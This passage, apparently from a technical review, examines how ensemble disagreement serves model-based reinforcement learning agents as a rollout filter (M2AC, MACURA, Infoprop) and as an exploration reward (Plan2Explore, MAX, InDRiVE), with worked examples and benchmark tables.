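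Some of this advantage could come from shorter rollouts. With a limit of ten steps, 73% of the transitions that M2AC keeps come from the first five, while MBPO keeps transitions from all ten steps equally. A random mask that kept the same share of transitions from each step as M2AC would be a fairer comparison. Pan and colleagues tried two other uncertainty measures in the mask on noisy Half Cheetah, and both did worse than the one-versus-rest score, which suggests that the ranking matters too.

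The score is also noisy, because it depends on which member the agent happens to pick. In the earlier cart example, five members predict positions from 0.9 to 1.1 metres with a predicted noise of 0.02. The score is 0.9 if the agent picks the middle member and 2.9 if it picks the lowest or highest. Lu and colleagues found that this score correlated only weakly with error on large datasets. In a pendulum test by Frauenknecht and colleagues, the score was low around the upright position, where the model's error was high.

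### Stopping the rollout

MACURA, the agent that Frauenknecht and colleagues built, ends a rollout at the first transition whose disagreement reaches a threshold $\kappa$, and discards that transition. It measures disagreement with the geometric Jensen-Shannon divergence, averaged over all pairs of members. The threshold is

$$\kappa=\frac{\xi}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat u_k,$$

where $K$ is the number of rounds of rollouts so far, and $\hat u_k$ is the 95th percentile of disagreement at the first imagined step in round $k$. Every rollout starts from a stored real state, so the first step shows how much the members disagree in familiar states. The factor $\xi$ sets how far above that level disagreement may go.

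The designer chooses the threshold $\xi$ for each task, from 0.3 on Walker to 30 on Hopper. This divergence grows with the square of the gap between two predictions, so a hundredfold range in $\xi$ corresponds to a tenfold range in the gap if the predicted noise stays the same. Frauenknecht and colleagues suggest starting at 1. They then raise $\xi$ if training becomes unstable late, when the threshold may be too strict, and lower it if training is unstable early, when the model is probably poor.

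MACURA also limits rollouts to ten steps, because small errors add up even if each one passes the threshold. Let $\Delta$ be the largest model error, in total variation distance, inside the region the agent trusts. The paper's bound allows the real return of a rollout to fall below its imagined return by

$$2r_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t(t+1)\Delta.$$

With $\gamma$ close to 1, this grows from $2r_{\max}\Delta$ for one step to about $110\,r_{\max}\Delta$ for ten.

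The proof requires the rollout to end when either the imagined or the real trajectory leaves the trusted region. The agent sees only the imagined trajectory, so Frauenknecht and colleagues assume the two stay close. This assumption would fail if an imagined robot got back on its feet while the real one stayed on its back, which Berger and colleagues suggest can happen in latent models.

MACURA learned faster than MBPO and M2AC on most of the five MuJoCo tasks tested, especially Humanoid and Ant, with five runs each. But in the main comparison, only MACURA added exploratory noise to its actions in the real environment. When MBPO used the same noise and its own tuned rollout schedules, it could compete with MACURA on some tasks. When no agent used noise, MACURA was still the best on most tasks, so the noise doesn't explain the whole gain.

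Tests that changed one part of MACURA at a time on Humanoid say more about its stopping rule:

- **M2AC's ranking rule instead of the threshold.** Returns fell substantially.
- **M2AC's one-versus-rest score with MACURA's threshold.** The agent reached a return of about 7,000, then collapsed.
- **A fixed threshold.** With $\kappa$ at 150 or 300 throughout, training became unstable, at a different stage for each value.
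- **A very low $\xi$.** Training also became unstable, probably because the value function overfitted to the narrow range of data that passed.

These results suggest that the choice of measure and the changing threshold both matter, and that a stricter filter isn't always safer. But they come from a single task, and changing the measure also changes how much data passes the filter.

Small errors can each pass a per-step threshold and still add up to ruin a rollout. Infoprop, from *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), tracks how much the model's errors have corrupted a rollout so far. It also changes how the agent samples each imagined step.

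When an agent picks a random ensemble member at each step, it adds the disagreement between members to the environment's own noise. Suppose real randomness adds 0.01 to the variance of a cart's position at each step, and the members' mean predictions have a variance of 0.005. After ten steps, the imagined positions have a variance of 0.15, compared with 0.10 for the real ones.

Infoprop removes the extra spread by treating the environment's randomness as a signal and the disagreement as noise that corrupts it. A one-dimensional example with normal distributions shows how this can work. Let $a^2$ be the variance of the environment, $e^2$ the variance between members, $\mu$ the estimated mean, and $x$ a sample from a random member. The standard estimate of the signal behind $x$ has mean and variance

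$$\mu+G(x-\mu)\quad\text{and}\quad(1-G)\,a^2,\qquad\text{where } G=\frac{a^2}{a^2+e^2}.$$

If the agent draws its next state from this distribution, the total variance over many samples is

$$G^2(a^2+e^2)+(1-G)a^2=a^2,$$

so only the real randomness remains. In the cart example, $G$ is two thirds. As disagreement grows, $G$ falls and the sample reveals less about the signal. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* similarly describes Infoprop's distribution for a given sample as growing more random when the model is uncertain.

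Infoprop's stopping rule limits the accumulated corruption, and *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* adds a limit on the corruption at each step. Suppose, as a simplification, that corruption adds up across steps and that the limits are 1 per step and 3 in total. A rollout with a corruption of 0.4 at every step stays within the per-step limit but exceeds the total limit at the eighth step.

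Kurutach and colleagues credit the variation between ensemble members with keeping the policy from overfitting to the model. Infoprop removes much of that variation, so it may make overfitting more likely.

Aghabozorgi and colleagues ran Infoprop themselves on Humanoid-run, where it scored 0.08 after a million steps and WIMLE scored 0.56. On the MuJoCo version of Humanoid, WIMLE matched or exceeded Infoprop over four runs. Infoprop's low score on Humanoid-run may have little to do with its stopping rule, since MACURA and M2AC also failed on a related Control Suite task, humanoid-stand, until Barkley and Fridovich-Keil changed how the dynamics models learn.

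### Removing the cut-off

A planner that searches the model at test time may need a stopping rule even more. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) adds a planner to policies already trained with MBPO, to help them cope with changes to the robot, such as a heavier torso or different friction. The planner uses the learned model and needs no further training. After each predicted step, the method shifts the state, within a set distance, in the direction that most lowers its estimated value. The planner then looks for actions that still do well.

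Both the shifts and the search push rollouts away from the data, so the method ends a rollout when

$$\max_{i,j}\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert>h,$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the members' predictions and $h$ is a fixed threshold. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, this planner was more robust than the original MBPO policy. Without the cut-off, it did worse than the original policy.

This is the clearest case here of a disagreement rule preventing harm, but Herremans and colleagues report this test only for Reacher. They also didn't compare the cut-off with one that ends the same number of rollouts at random. Shorter rollouts might also have prevented the harm, although the results on Reacher hardly depended on the maximum rollout length.

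The threshold was tuned by hand, by alternately increasing the shifts and lowering the threshold until robustness stopped improving. This gave thresholds of 0.05 on Reacher and 5.0 on Hopper. The threshold is a distance between predicted states, so it depends on the units and on how much the ensemble members disagree on each task.

### Order or size?

A batch of ten imagined transitions shows how a ranking differs from a fixed threshold. The mask ranks the transitions and keeps the half with the least disagreement, and the threshold keeps every transition with a spread below 0.12. The last column applies the same threshold after every spread shrinks tenfold while the true errors stay the same.

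| Transition | Spread | True error | Mask | Threshold | Threshold, spreads ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.06 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.90 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.12 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.10 | Drop | Drop | Keep |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Drop | Drop | Keep |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Drop | Drop | Keep |
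| 9 | 0.80 | 1.00 | Drop | Drop | Keep |
| 10 | 1.50 | 2.00 | Drop | Drop | Drop |

The mask keeps the same five transitions in both cases because their order doesn't change. The threshold admits nine transitions instead of five, and the average error of the admitted data rises from 0.23 to 0.34. WIMLE's weight for transition 10 would rise from 0.40 to 0.87.

But the mask keeps the same transitions even when the errors change in scale along with the spreads. If both shrank tenfold because the model improved, the threshold would correctly admit nine transitions, while the mask would still discard four of them, even though they are now accurate. Early in training, both might be ten times larger than in the table. The threshold would then admit no transitions, while the mask would still keep five, including one with an error of 9.

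The other rules fall between these two extremes:

| Rule | What it needs from disagreement | What would mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| M2AC's mask | The right order within a batch | Bad predictions with less disagreement than good ones |
| STEVE | The right relative size across rollout lengths | Too little spread in the dynamics models but not in the value functions |
| MACURA | The right size relative to earlier first steps | Disagreement that shrinks during training while errors remain |
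| Infoprop | The right size relative to the environment's noise | Too little disagreement, or a wrong estimate of the noise |
| WIMLE | The right absolute size | Any error in scale |
| Herremans and colleagues' cut-off | The right absolute size | Any error in scale |

MACURA's threshold $\kappa$ scales with the disagreement, so it corrects for disagreement that is too small or too large by a constant factor. But it adjusts slowly when that factor changes during training, because it averages over all past rounds. Suppose $\xi=1$ and the 95th percentile of disagreement is 1 in each of the first nine rounds. In the tenth, the gaps between members shrink tenfold while their predicted noise stays the same, so every divergence falls a hundredfold. The threshold falls only to about 0.9. A transition whose disagreement would have been 50 now has a disagreement of 0.5, which is below the threshold.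 If its error hasn't changed, the agent trains on a prediction it would previously have rejected.

When a rule depends on the absolute size of the disagreement, tuning can correct a constant error in its scale, but not one that changes during training or over a rollout.

### Errors that pass every rule

Transition 4 in the batch has a spread of 0.08 and an error of 0.90. Both the mask and the threshold keep it, and WIMLE gives it a weight of 0.93. Most of this error is shared by the ensemble members, and none of these rules can detect a shared error because they use only the members' predictions. Lowering the threshold below 0.08 would remove transition 4, but it would also remove transition 5, whose prediction is fairly accurate.

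Filtering also changes which errors the policy learns from. Transition 4 accounts for 18% of the total error in the full batch, but 80% of the error in the five transitions that the mask keeps. The filter still helps because the total error in those five is much smaller. But the ensemble members share most of the remaining error, and a policy that trains on this data for thousands of updates can learn to exploit it without causing disagreement.

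## How does Plan2Explore use disagreement as a reward?

The Plan2Explore agent looks for disagreement instead of avoiding it. Without being given a task, it collects real data where its ensemble members disagree and builds a world model that can later help it learn many tasks. It explores well in simulation, but the evidence for this comes almost entirely from later task performance, not from measurements of model error.

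### Two earlier agents

Some tasks give an agent almost no reward to learn from. A robot arm that earns a point only for a finished stack of blocks may move at random for days without earning one. Until it earns one, the agent can pursue an intrinsic reward, which it computes for itself. A popular intrinsic reward is curiosity, which rewards the agent for outcomes that its dynamics model predicts badly.

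In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) rewarded disagreement instead of prediction error. Their agent trains five networks, each with its own initial weights and bootstrap sample, to predict features of the next observation. The reward is the variance of the five predictions, an idea they took from Query by Committee.

This reward depends only on the predictions, so the agent can compute it without knowing what happens next. On short tasks, the agent can also calculate directly how a small change in its action would change the reward. A real robot arm trained this way learned to touch objects in under 1,000 attempts. With objects it had never seen, it made contact about 67% of the time, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a policy trained on prediction error. But the two trained policies also differed in training method, so the reward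 may not explain the whole difference between their results.

*Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2018) introduced MAX, an agent that plans its exploration. MAX trains a policy inside its ensemble, with disagreement as the only reward, and then runs that policy in the real environment. One test used a chain of 50 states, with the left and right actions swapped in about half of them. Using only three networks, MAX tried every transition within about 15 episodes. Two model-free agents had tried about 40% of them after 60 episodes.

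With 32 networks, MAX also steered a simulated four-legged robot to the far end of a U-shaped maze in 40 episodes, while agents that didn't plan had got only about halfway by then. But none of the agents could use their models afterwards to carry out tasks in the maze, which Shyam and colleagues partly blame on errors that compound over long plans.

### From images to a task

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, introduced Plan2Explore, which explores from camera images. It starts with a few random episodes, then repeats these steps:

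1. It trains a world model, built around an RSSM, on all the images and actions so far.
2. It trains five small networks to predict the encoder's features for the next image from the current latent state and action.
3. It runs imagined rollouts from recorded situations. The RSSM predicts each next latent state, and the five networks' disagreement supplies the reward.
4. It trains an exploration policy on these rollouts to maximise the total reward.
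5. It runs the policy in the real environment and stores the new images.

If network $k$ predicts features $\mu_k$ and the average prediction is $\bar\mu$, the intrinsic reward is

$$D(s,a)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2,$$

with $K=5$. The agent trains the policy with the method from Dreamer, which also learns a value function, so the policy can take account of disagreement beyond the end of the rollout.

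The five networks don't generate the rollout, so their disagreement is only an indirect measure of the RSSM's error. If the RSSM wrongly predicts that a robot can walk through a wall, the networks score the imagined room behind it as if the robot had reached it. But unlike the networks in Berger and colleagues' test, these five are trained on a target that comes from the next real image.

Plan2Explore also avoids most of the computation that an ensemble of full models would need, because its ensemble consists of small networks on top of a shared world model. *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020) points out that a vision model can fill a whole GPU, so an ensemble of full models may need one GPU per member. Its own method, which explores with an adversarial objective, did better than ensemble methods when limited computation kept their ensembles small.

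Once exploration ends, the designer supplies a reward function for a task. The agent uses it to label the stored data with rewards, trains a reward predictor, and trains a new policy inside the world model. In the paper, zero-shot means the agent takes no further steps in the real environment for the task, while few-shot means it also collects some episodes while pursuing the task.

### Disagreement as information gain

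Plan2Explore's reward approximates how much the agent expects to learn from an action. Let $w$ be the unknown parameters of the true dynamics and $y$ the outcome of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agent's belief about the parameters is $p(w)$ before it sees the outcome and $p(w\mid y)$ afterwards. The KL divergence between these two beliefs measures what it has learned. Since the agent doesn't know the outcome in advance, it averages over the outcomes it considers possible:

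$$I=\int p(y)\int p(w\mid y)\,\ln\frac{p(w\mid y)}{p(w)}\,dw\,dy.$$

Every term here also depends on $s$ and $a$. By Bayes' rule, the fraction equals $p(y\mid w)/p(y)$. Substituting this and splitting the logarithm gives

$$I=\underbrace{H[y]}_{\text{total uncertainty}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\,H[y\mid w]}_{\text{uncertainty if the dynamics were known}},$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is.

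Suppose the agent is about to flip a coin. If it knows the coin is fair, both terms are 1 bit, so it expects to learn nothing. If it knows the coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, the first term is still 1 bit but the second is zero, so one flip gives it 1 bit of information.

Sekar and colleagues reduce this formula to the variance of the predictions in three steps:

- **The ensemble represents the belief.** The agent treats its five networks as the only possible versions of the dynamics, all equally likely.
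- **The noise is the same everywhere.** Each network predicts a normal distribution with the same fixed variance, so the second term is a constant that the agent can ignore.
- **Variance replaces entropy.** The entropy of a mixture of normal distributions has no convenient formula, but it tends to rise as their means move apart.

The second assumption matters when some outcomes are noisier than others. In the earlier cart example, the five members predict positions between 0.9 and 1.1 metres. Trying the action yields about 1.7 bits of information if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 metres, but only 0.08 bits if it is 0.2 metres, because one result with that much noise hardly helps to tell the predictions apart. Plan2Explore's reward is the same in both cases. Sekar and colleagues argue that the reward still measures information about the average outcome.

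MAX includes the predicted noise through the Jensen-Rényi divergence, which is related to the measures described earlier and has a closed-form expression for mixtures of normal distributions. But in continuous tasks, Shyam and colleagues replace each predicted variance with a blend of 90% fixed upper limit and 10% prediction, partly to keep the agent from wasting effort on matching tiny variances in nearly deterministic environments. This makes MAX's reward more similar to Plan2Explore's in practice than their formulas suggest.

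The third assumption changes the reward for very large disagreements. If one of five networks is right, an observation can provide at most $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3, bits of information, which is enough to identify that network. Variance has no upper limit, so moving the predictions ten times further apart multiplies the reward by 100, even if the observation would already have identified the right network.

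Both agents also add up the reward over a planned sequence as if they would learn nothing along the way. They therefore give a second visit to a state the same reward as the first, although they usually learn less from it. In the chain environment, this led MAX to plan loops between two uncertain states instead of visits to many different ones.

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a reward based on information gain falls to zero as the agent becomes certain about the dynamics. They note that earlier work, including MAX and Plan2Explore, had no such analysis. An ensemble only approximates the belief about the dynamics used in the proof, so its disagreement could fall too slowly, or fall while the model is still wrong.

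### Planning for novelty instead of returning to it

An agent rewarded for prediction error has to see an outcome before it can compute the reward. Suppose a robot opens a door by accident and sees an unfamiliar room. The large prediction error trains its policy to return to the door, but by then the model has trained on images of the room, and there may be little left to learn. The robot has to unlearn this behaviour before it can explore elsewhere, a problem Shyam and colleagues call over-commitment.

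With disagreement as the reward, the agent can estimate the reward for opening a door it has never opened. If it also has a dynamics model, it can plan the ten steps needed to reach that door. MAX also relearns its exploration policy from scratch every 25 real steps, using the latest disagreement, to avoid over-commitment.

An agent can also plan without disagreement, by training another network to predict how large its prediction error will be in each situation and then planning towards situations with large predicted errors. Sekar and colleagues built their curiosity baseline this way, so their experiments can partly separate the effect of planning from the effect of the reward.

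### The random television

A standard test of exploration puts an agent in a maze with a television on the wall. Each time the agent presses a button, the screen shows a random image. Since the agent can't predict the next image, an agent rewarded for prediction error may keep pressing the button instead of exploring the maze.

Suppose the screen shows either 0 or 10, with equal probability. The best single prediction is 5, and its expected squared error is 25 no matter how many times the agent watches. If each ensemble member learns the average of a bootstrap sample of $n$ past screens, the variance between the members' predictions is about $25/n$. After 100 screens, the expected error is still about 25, but the disagreement has fallen to about 0.25.

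Pathak and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another 0, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward for prediction error stayed higher for the 1s, but disagreement fell almost to zero for both digits.

They then put an agent in a 3D maze where it also earned a reward for reaching a goal. Disagreement worked about as well as prediction error when the maze had no television, and better when it had one. Disagreement also did better on Atari games in which the environment repeated the agent's previous action half the time.

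But the ensemble members need enough data before they agree on the average outcome. If the disagreement in an unexplored corridor is 0.1, the agent in the example will prefer the screen until it has watched it 250 times. It will prefer a noisier screen for longer. Shyam and colleagues saw a similar effect when they changed the first state of the chain so that the agent stayed there or moved on at random. The networks had been trained on different outcomes for the same input, and their disagreement near the start masked the smaller uncertainty at the far end. MAX still explored the chain, but more slowly.

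Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, make the same criticism of uncertainty-based rewards, saying that agents using them eventually escape the noise but waste many samples first. They instead reward the agent for learning progress. A second network estimates how large the dynamics model's error was before its latest update, and the reward is how far the error has fallen since. On the random screen, the error soon stops falling, so the reward averages about zero. Hou and colleagues report that their reward settled faster and their agent explored more of a maze than the baselines, which include the ensemble from Pathak and colleagues. But computing this reward requires the real outcome, so the method cannot directly evaluate an untried action.

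Disagreement can also fade before the networks predict accurately. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot that plays with a bunch of keys. The movement of each key isn't random, but it's so hard to predict that the networks may all learn to predict the average outcome. This keeps the robot from playing with the keys forever, but it also removes the incentive to collect data that a better model could learn from, so the shared error remains. An agent that uses disagreement to filter out unreliable predictions would miss the same error and train on bad predictions.

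### Results on 20 control tasks

Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, using only images. They ran each experiment three times. In the zero-shot test, the agents explored for 3.5 million steps. In the few-shot test, they explored for 1 million and then collected 150,000 steps for the task. Dreamer received the task reward throughout and took the same total number of steps. The table shows average scores, with a maximum of 1,000 per task:

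| Agent | How it collected data | Zero-shot, 20 tasks | Few-shot, 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan2Explore | Planned towards disagreement | 564 | 644 |
| Curiosity | Planned towards prediction error | 489 | 538 |
| Retrospective | Sought disagreement, planning only one step ahead | Not run on all tasks | 259 |
| MAX, adapted to images | Planned towards Jensen-Rényi divergence | Not run on all tasks | 210 |
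| Random | Took random actions | 342 | 155 |
| Dreamer | Pursued the task reward | 695 | 700 |

Plan2Explore reached 81% of Dreamer's average without task-specific data, and 92% after the few-shot phase. On Hopper Hop, it beat Dreamer in both tests.

Planning seems to have mattered more than the choice of reward. In the few-shot test, replacing disagreement with prediction error lowered the average score by 16%, while limiting planning to one step lowered it by 60%. The simulated robots have deterministic dynamics, so these tasks don't test disagreement's main advantage, which is that it fades when outcomes are random.

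The results also varied a lot by task. In the zero-shot test, Plan2Explore had the best score of the agents without task rewards on ten tasks, Curiosity on six, and random actions on four. About half of Plan2Explore's average lead over Curiosity came from one task, Pendulum Swingup, where Plan2Explore scored 793 and Curiosity scored 57. On Quadruped Walk, Plan2Explore scored 183, against 368 for Curiosity and 921 for Dreamer. On the harder Reacher task, it scored 67, against 438 for Dreamer.

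MAX's low scores are weak evidence against its reward. Shyam and colleagues designed MAX for physical states, and Sekar and colleagues had to adapt it to images. The adapted version did worse than random actions on several tasks, so something other than the reward may have caused the low scores.

Another test supports the claim that exploration produces a more general world model. Sekar and colleagues trained Dreamer to make a simulated cheetah run forward, then used the data from that task to train it to run backward, flip forward and flip backward. It did about as well on these tasks as an agent trained on random data. Plan2Explore did better on all three because its data wasn't limited to running forward.

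Harder tasks can require longer exploration. In *Planning Goals for Exploration*, Hu, Chang and colleagues (2023) compared their agent, PEG, with Plan2Explore on four tasks, with ten runs each. On the hardest task, stacking three blocks with a robot arm, PEG succeeded about 30% of the time and Plan2Explore almost 0%. PEG first sends the robot towards a goal predicted to lead to good exploration, then switches to an exploration policy trained on Plan2Explore's reward. This suggests that the reward was useful on this task, but that the agent needed help reaching good places to start exploring.

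### Exploring before learning to drive

*InDRiVE* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) applied the same idea to a simulated car. A DreamerV3 agent explored one town in the CARLA driving simulator for 500,000 steps. Its reward was the disagreement among eight small networks that predict the probabilities of the next latent state's categories. Khanzada and Kwon compared this reward with two other intrinsic rewards in the same agent. The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) rewards prediction error in a feature space. Random network distillation (RND) trains a network to copy a fixed random network and rewards the copying error, which is usually larger in unfamiliar situations.

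They first froze each exploration policy and tested it in a second, unseen town. They then trained task policies for 10,000 steps in the original town, without changing the world model, and tested these in the second town too. A drive succeeded if the car completed a route without a collision or crossing a lane marking. The table shows success rates in the second town, averaged over four routes and five training runs:

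| Reward before task training | Exploration policy | After training on lane following | After training on collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 73.2% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| RND | 55.8% | 95.0% | 88.8% |
| ICM | 48.6% | 79.6% | 85.0% |
| Task reward throughout | Not applicable | 89.0% | 88.4% |

Surprisingly, a policy trained only to seek disagreement completes almost three-quarters of its drives. This may be partly because a collision or lane crossing ended the episode during exploration, so the car could collect more disagreement by driving carefully.

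This may also make the comparison between rewards unfair. In the paper's formulas, disagreement is never negative, so the agent always loses future reward when an episode ends. The ICM and RND rewards have their running average subtracted, which brings them close to zero on average and removes most of this incentive to keep driving. If the code matches the formulas, some of the advantage in the first column could come from how the rewards are scaled. A fairer test would scale all three the same way.

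This incentive has less influence on the results after task training, although each task policy starts from the exploration policy. Disagreement was best for collision avoidance, but RND was slightly better for lane following. The driving task was also simplified, with roads and vehicles already labelled in the images, nine possible actions and no brake.

### Task performance is not model error

Sekar and colleagues report task returns, Khanzada and Kwon report success rates, and Pathak and colleagues report game scores and how often a robot touched objects. These are reasonable measures of useful exploration, but they don't measure whether disagreement was high where the model was wrong. An agent can get a high return because its data happens to suit the task. On three tasks in which a robot finger turns an object, random actions produced better zero-shot policies than Plan2Explore.

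Shyam and colleagues come closest to testing directly whether disagreement tracks error. They measured each network's accuracy on the chain as training progressed, and all three networks learned every transition in under 20 episodes. The networks nearly always agreed on transitions they had seen and disagreed on the rest. But the chain is an easy case because its left and right actions were swapped at random. No network could infer an untried transition, so disagreement and error naturally occurred together.

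Wen and colleagues found that disagreement in DreamerV3 hardly changed under random actions, which is a reason to test in larger world models whether disagreement tracks error. A Plan2Explore agent can supply part of the evidence because it seeks out states where its ensemble members disagree. Comparing the disagreement before each real step with the prediction error afterwards would reveal false alarms, where disagreement is high but error is low. It would miss many errors on which the members agree, because the agent has little reason to visit states where this happens. Data from other policies could cover those states.

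### Can the explorer exploit its own reward?

Plan2Explore maximises imagined disagreement, so it's subject to the optimizer's curse, just like an agent that maximises imagined task reward. Suppose an agent chooses among 100 plans that are equally uncertain, and estimates each plan's variance from five members' predictions of a single number. If the predictions are normally distributed, the highest estimate will on average be more than three times the true variance. The effect should be smaller in Plan2Explore, which averages over 1,024 features and many steps, but the features aren't independent, so it won't disappear.

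The RSSM can also predict a route that doesn't exist. If it predicts that the robot can walk through a wall into an unfamiliar room, the policy may send the robot into the wall. The attempt wastes time, but exploration is meant to find such errors, so exploiting the model's errors does less harm here, at least in simulation, than when an agent pursues a task.

PEG's behaviour in a maze resembles this kind of exploitation but isn't clear evidence of it. Early in training, PEG set some goals inside a wall, and these goals disappeared as the agent updated its world model and policy. However, PEG scores a goal by where the robot is likely to end up, so an impossible goal can still lead the robot in a useful direction. Hu and colleagues do suggest that PEG's reliance on imagined rollouts may be a weakness in long tasks.

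Disagreement that is too low is harder to correct. Ensemble members may share an error or, as Berger and colleagues propose, a long imagined rollout may drift back to familiar latent states. In both cases, the predicted reward for visiting the poorly modeled states is low, so the agent may never collect the data that would show its model is wrong.

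## Can one agent both seek and avoid disagreement?

An agent can both seek and avoid disagreement if it does each in a different kind of decision. If a bonus and an equal penalty for disagreement were applied to the same reward, they would cancel. An online agent decides which actions to take in the real environment and which imagined transitions to learn from. It can visit states where the model is uncertain, because the results will improve the model, and still avoid training its policy on the model's predictions about those states.

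### What each mistake costs

Suppose a delivery robot is choosing between three routes to a loading bay, along a long corridor, up a steep ramp or through a closed glass door. The ensemble members disagree about the ramp, but their errors cancel and the mean prediction is right, so the disagreement overestimates the error. They all predict that the robot can drive through the door, so disagreement is low even though the error is large.

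| | False alarm: the ramp | Miss: the glass door |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that seeks disagreement | Drives up the ramp several times and learns little | Gets no bonus for approaching the door, so may never find out that it's solid |
| Agent that avoids disagreement | Takes the long corridor, although the ramp is safe and faster | Trains a policy that drives into the glass |

Collecting more data corrects some of these mistakes. Each trip the explorer makes up the ramp adds data that brings the ensemble members' predictions closer together, so its false alarm fades. The cautious agent never collects that data, so its false alarm lasts. The explorer can overlook the glass door indefinitely, but the agent trying to make deliveries hits it and records the collision.

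The two uses also need different signals. An explorer should look for errors that more data can remove, but a cautious agent should avoid any large error. In the earlier example of the unrecorded load, low disagreement is the right signal for the explorer because more trips wouldn't reduce the error, but it misleads an agent planning a tight turn.

### Visiting an uncertain place, or staying away

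Suppose the spread of the members' predictions for the ramp starts at 0.5 metres and falls to $0.5/\sqrt{1+n}$ after $n$ visits. An agent that trusts only predictions with a spread below 0.2 metres needs six visits before it trusts the ramp. If it won't use the ramp until then, it never makes the first visit, so neither the disagreement nor any real error shrinks. A filter on imagined data still allows real visits, but it removes the imagined practice that would have led the policy to the ramp.

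Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, measured what an agent gains by collecting its own data. They trained DreamerV3 agents on 31 simulated tasks, with three runs each. One agent learned online. A second, with different initial weights, trained on the same batches in the same order, and a third had all the data from the start. Only the first agent acted in the environment during training.

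In a maze, the online agent reached the goal, but the two copies trained on its stored data did not. The places on the online agent's final route appeared a median of 650 times in that data, compared with 37 and 55 times for the copies' routes. The data corrected the online agent's errors but not those of the copies. The copies also did worse on many other tasks, and letting the second copy collect about 10% of its data itself generally closed the gap. The first copy still did worse on some tasks when it used the online agent's world model at every training step, so differences in how the policy learned mattered as well as differences in the world model.

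A cautious online agent does collect its own data, but mostly in places it already knows. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, prove a limit on what this data can guarantee. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the model's average error where the policy normally goes, and $\varepsilon_q$ its average error where the policy goes after a disturbance, such as a push. Then

$$\varepsilon_q \le \kappa\,\varepsilon_0,$$

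where $\kappa$ is the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a state and action after the disturbance and how often it does so normally. If a robot spends 20% of its time beside a wall after a push but only 0.1% normally, $\kappa$ is at least 200. An average error of 0.01 in normal running then guarantees nothing about recovery, because the errors are total variation distances and can't exceed 1 anyway. If the robot normally never goes near the wall, no finite $\kappa$ exists.

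### When exploitation exposes a shared error

Let $\hat r$ be the predicted reward and $u$ the disagreement. An agent that explores while pursuing a task maximises $\hat r+\beta u$, and a cautious agent maximises $\hat r-\alpha u$. When every ensemble member makes the same mistake, $u$ is zero and both scores reduce to $\hat r$. Either agent then behaves as if it had no ensemble, and the effect on its behaviour depends on whether the mistake makes the predicted reward too high or too low.

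If the earlier risky plan is worth 2 but all five members predict 10, the agent tries it and refits the model to the low return. If the plan is worth 10 but all five predict 2, neither the bonus nor the predicted reward gives the agent a reason to choose it over the safe plan worth 6. The agent then earns 4 less than it could each time, and its data contain no evidence of the loss.

Even an optimistic error may go undetected if the agent replans at every step and turns back before reaching the state where the prediction fails. Refitting the model also won't remove errors caused by a network that is too small or a missing sensor.

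### One policy with a bonus and a filter

Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (2026), use one disagreement signal for both purposes in a DreamerV3 agent. As in Plan2Explore, the signal comes from five small networks. The agent adds their disagreement, times a fixed weight, to the reward at each imagined step. Before the policy learns from the rollouts, a filter removes the most uncertain ones:

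1. It flags a step if its disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the running average for that depth in the rollout.
2. It discards a rollout if it has flagged at least a quarter of the steps.

The policy therefore earns more reward for uncertainty, up to a limit. The filter usually keeps rollouts that are only briefly uncertain. If disagreement were normally distributed and independent between steps, the filter would discard only about 3 in 10,000 rollouts of 15 steps. Real disagreement tends to persist from one step to the next, so the filter will discard more than that, mainly rollouts that stay unusually uncertain. But the limit depends on running averages from the policy's own rollouts, so it rises if the bonus leads the policy into more uncertain regions.

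On a highway task in the CARLA driving simulator, the agent earned an average reward of 476 after 100,000 steps, compared with 375 for DreamerV3, over five runs. It drove 28% farther than DreamerV3 and its crash intensity was 25% higher, so its crash intensity per metre was about the same. In the CARLA ablation, the bonus alone and the filter alone each beat DreamerV3, and the two together did best. Increasing the ensemble from three networks to five helped, but seven or ten did about as well as five.

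Liu and colleagues also found that a separate average for each depth worked better than a single average, because disagreement rose along the rollouts on all four of their benchmarks. Berger and colleagues saw no such rise in their RSSM agents when rollouts started from familiar states. The difference may come from the bonus, which trains the policy to seek uncertainty, or from the networks' different prediction targets.

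The ablation shows that both parts raise the return, but not that the filter removes the rollouts with the largest errors. Liu and colleagues don't compare disagreement with true error or test a filter that discards the same number of rollouts at random. The bonus also shapes the final policy, so the car may still seek uncertainty when its only task is to drive.

### One policy, with the sign reversed

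Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *COPlanner*, keep the bonus out of the policy's objective. Whenever the agent has to act, the policy proposes a few actions and the agent simulates a few steps after each one. It picks the action with the highest total of

$$\hat r+\alpha u.$$

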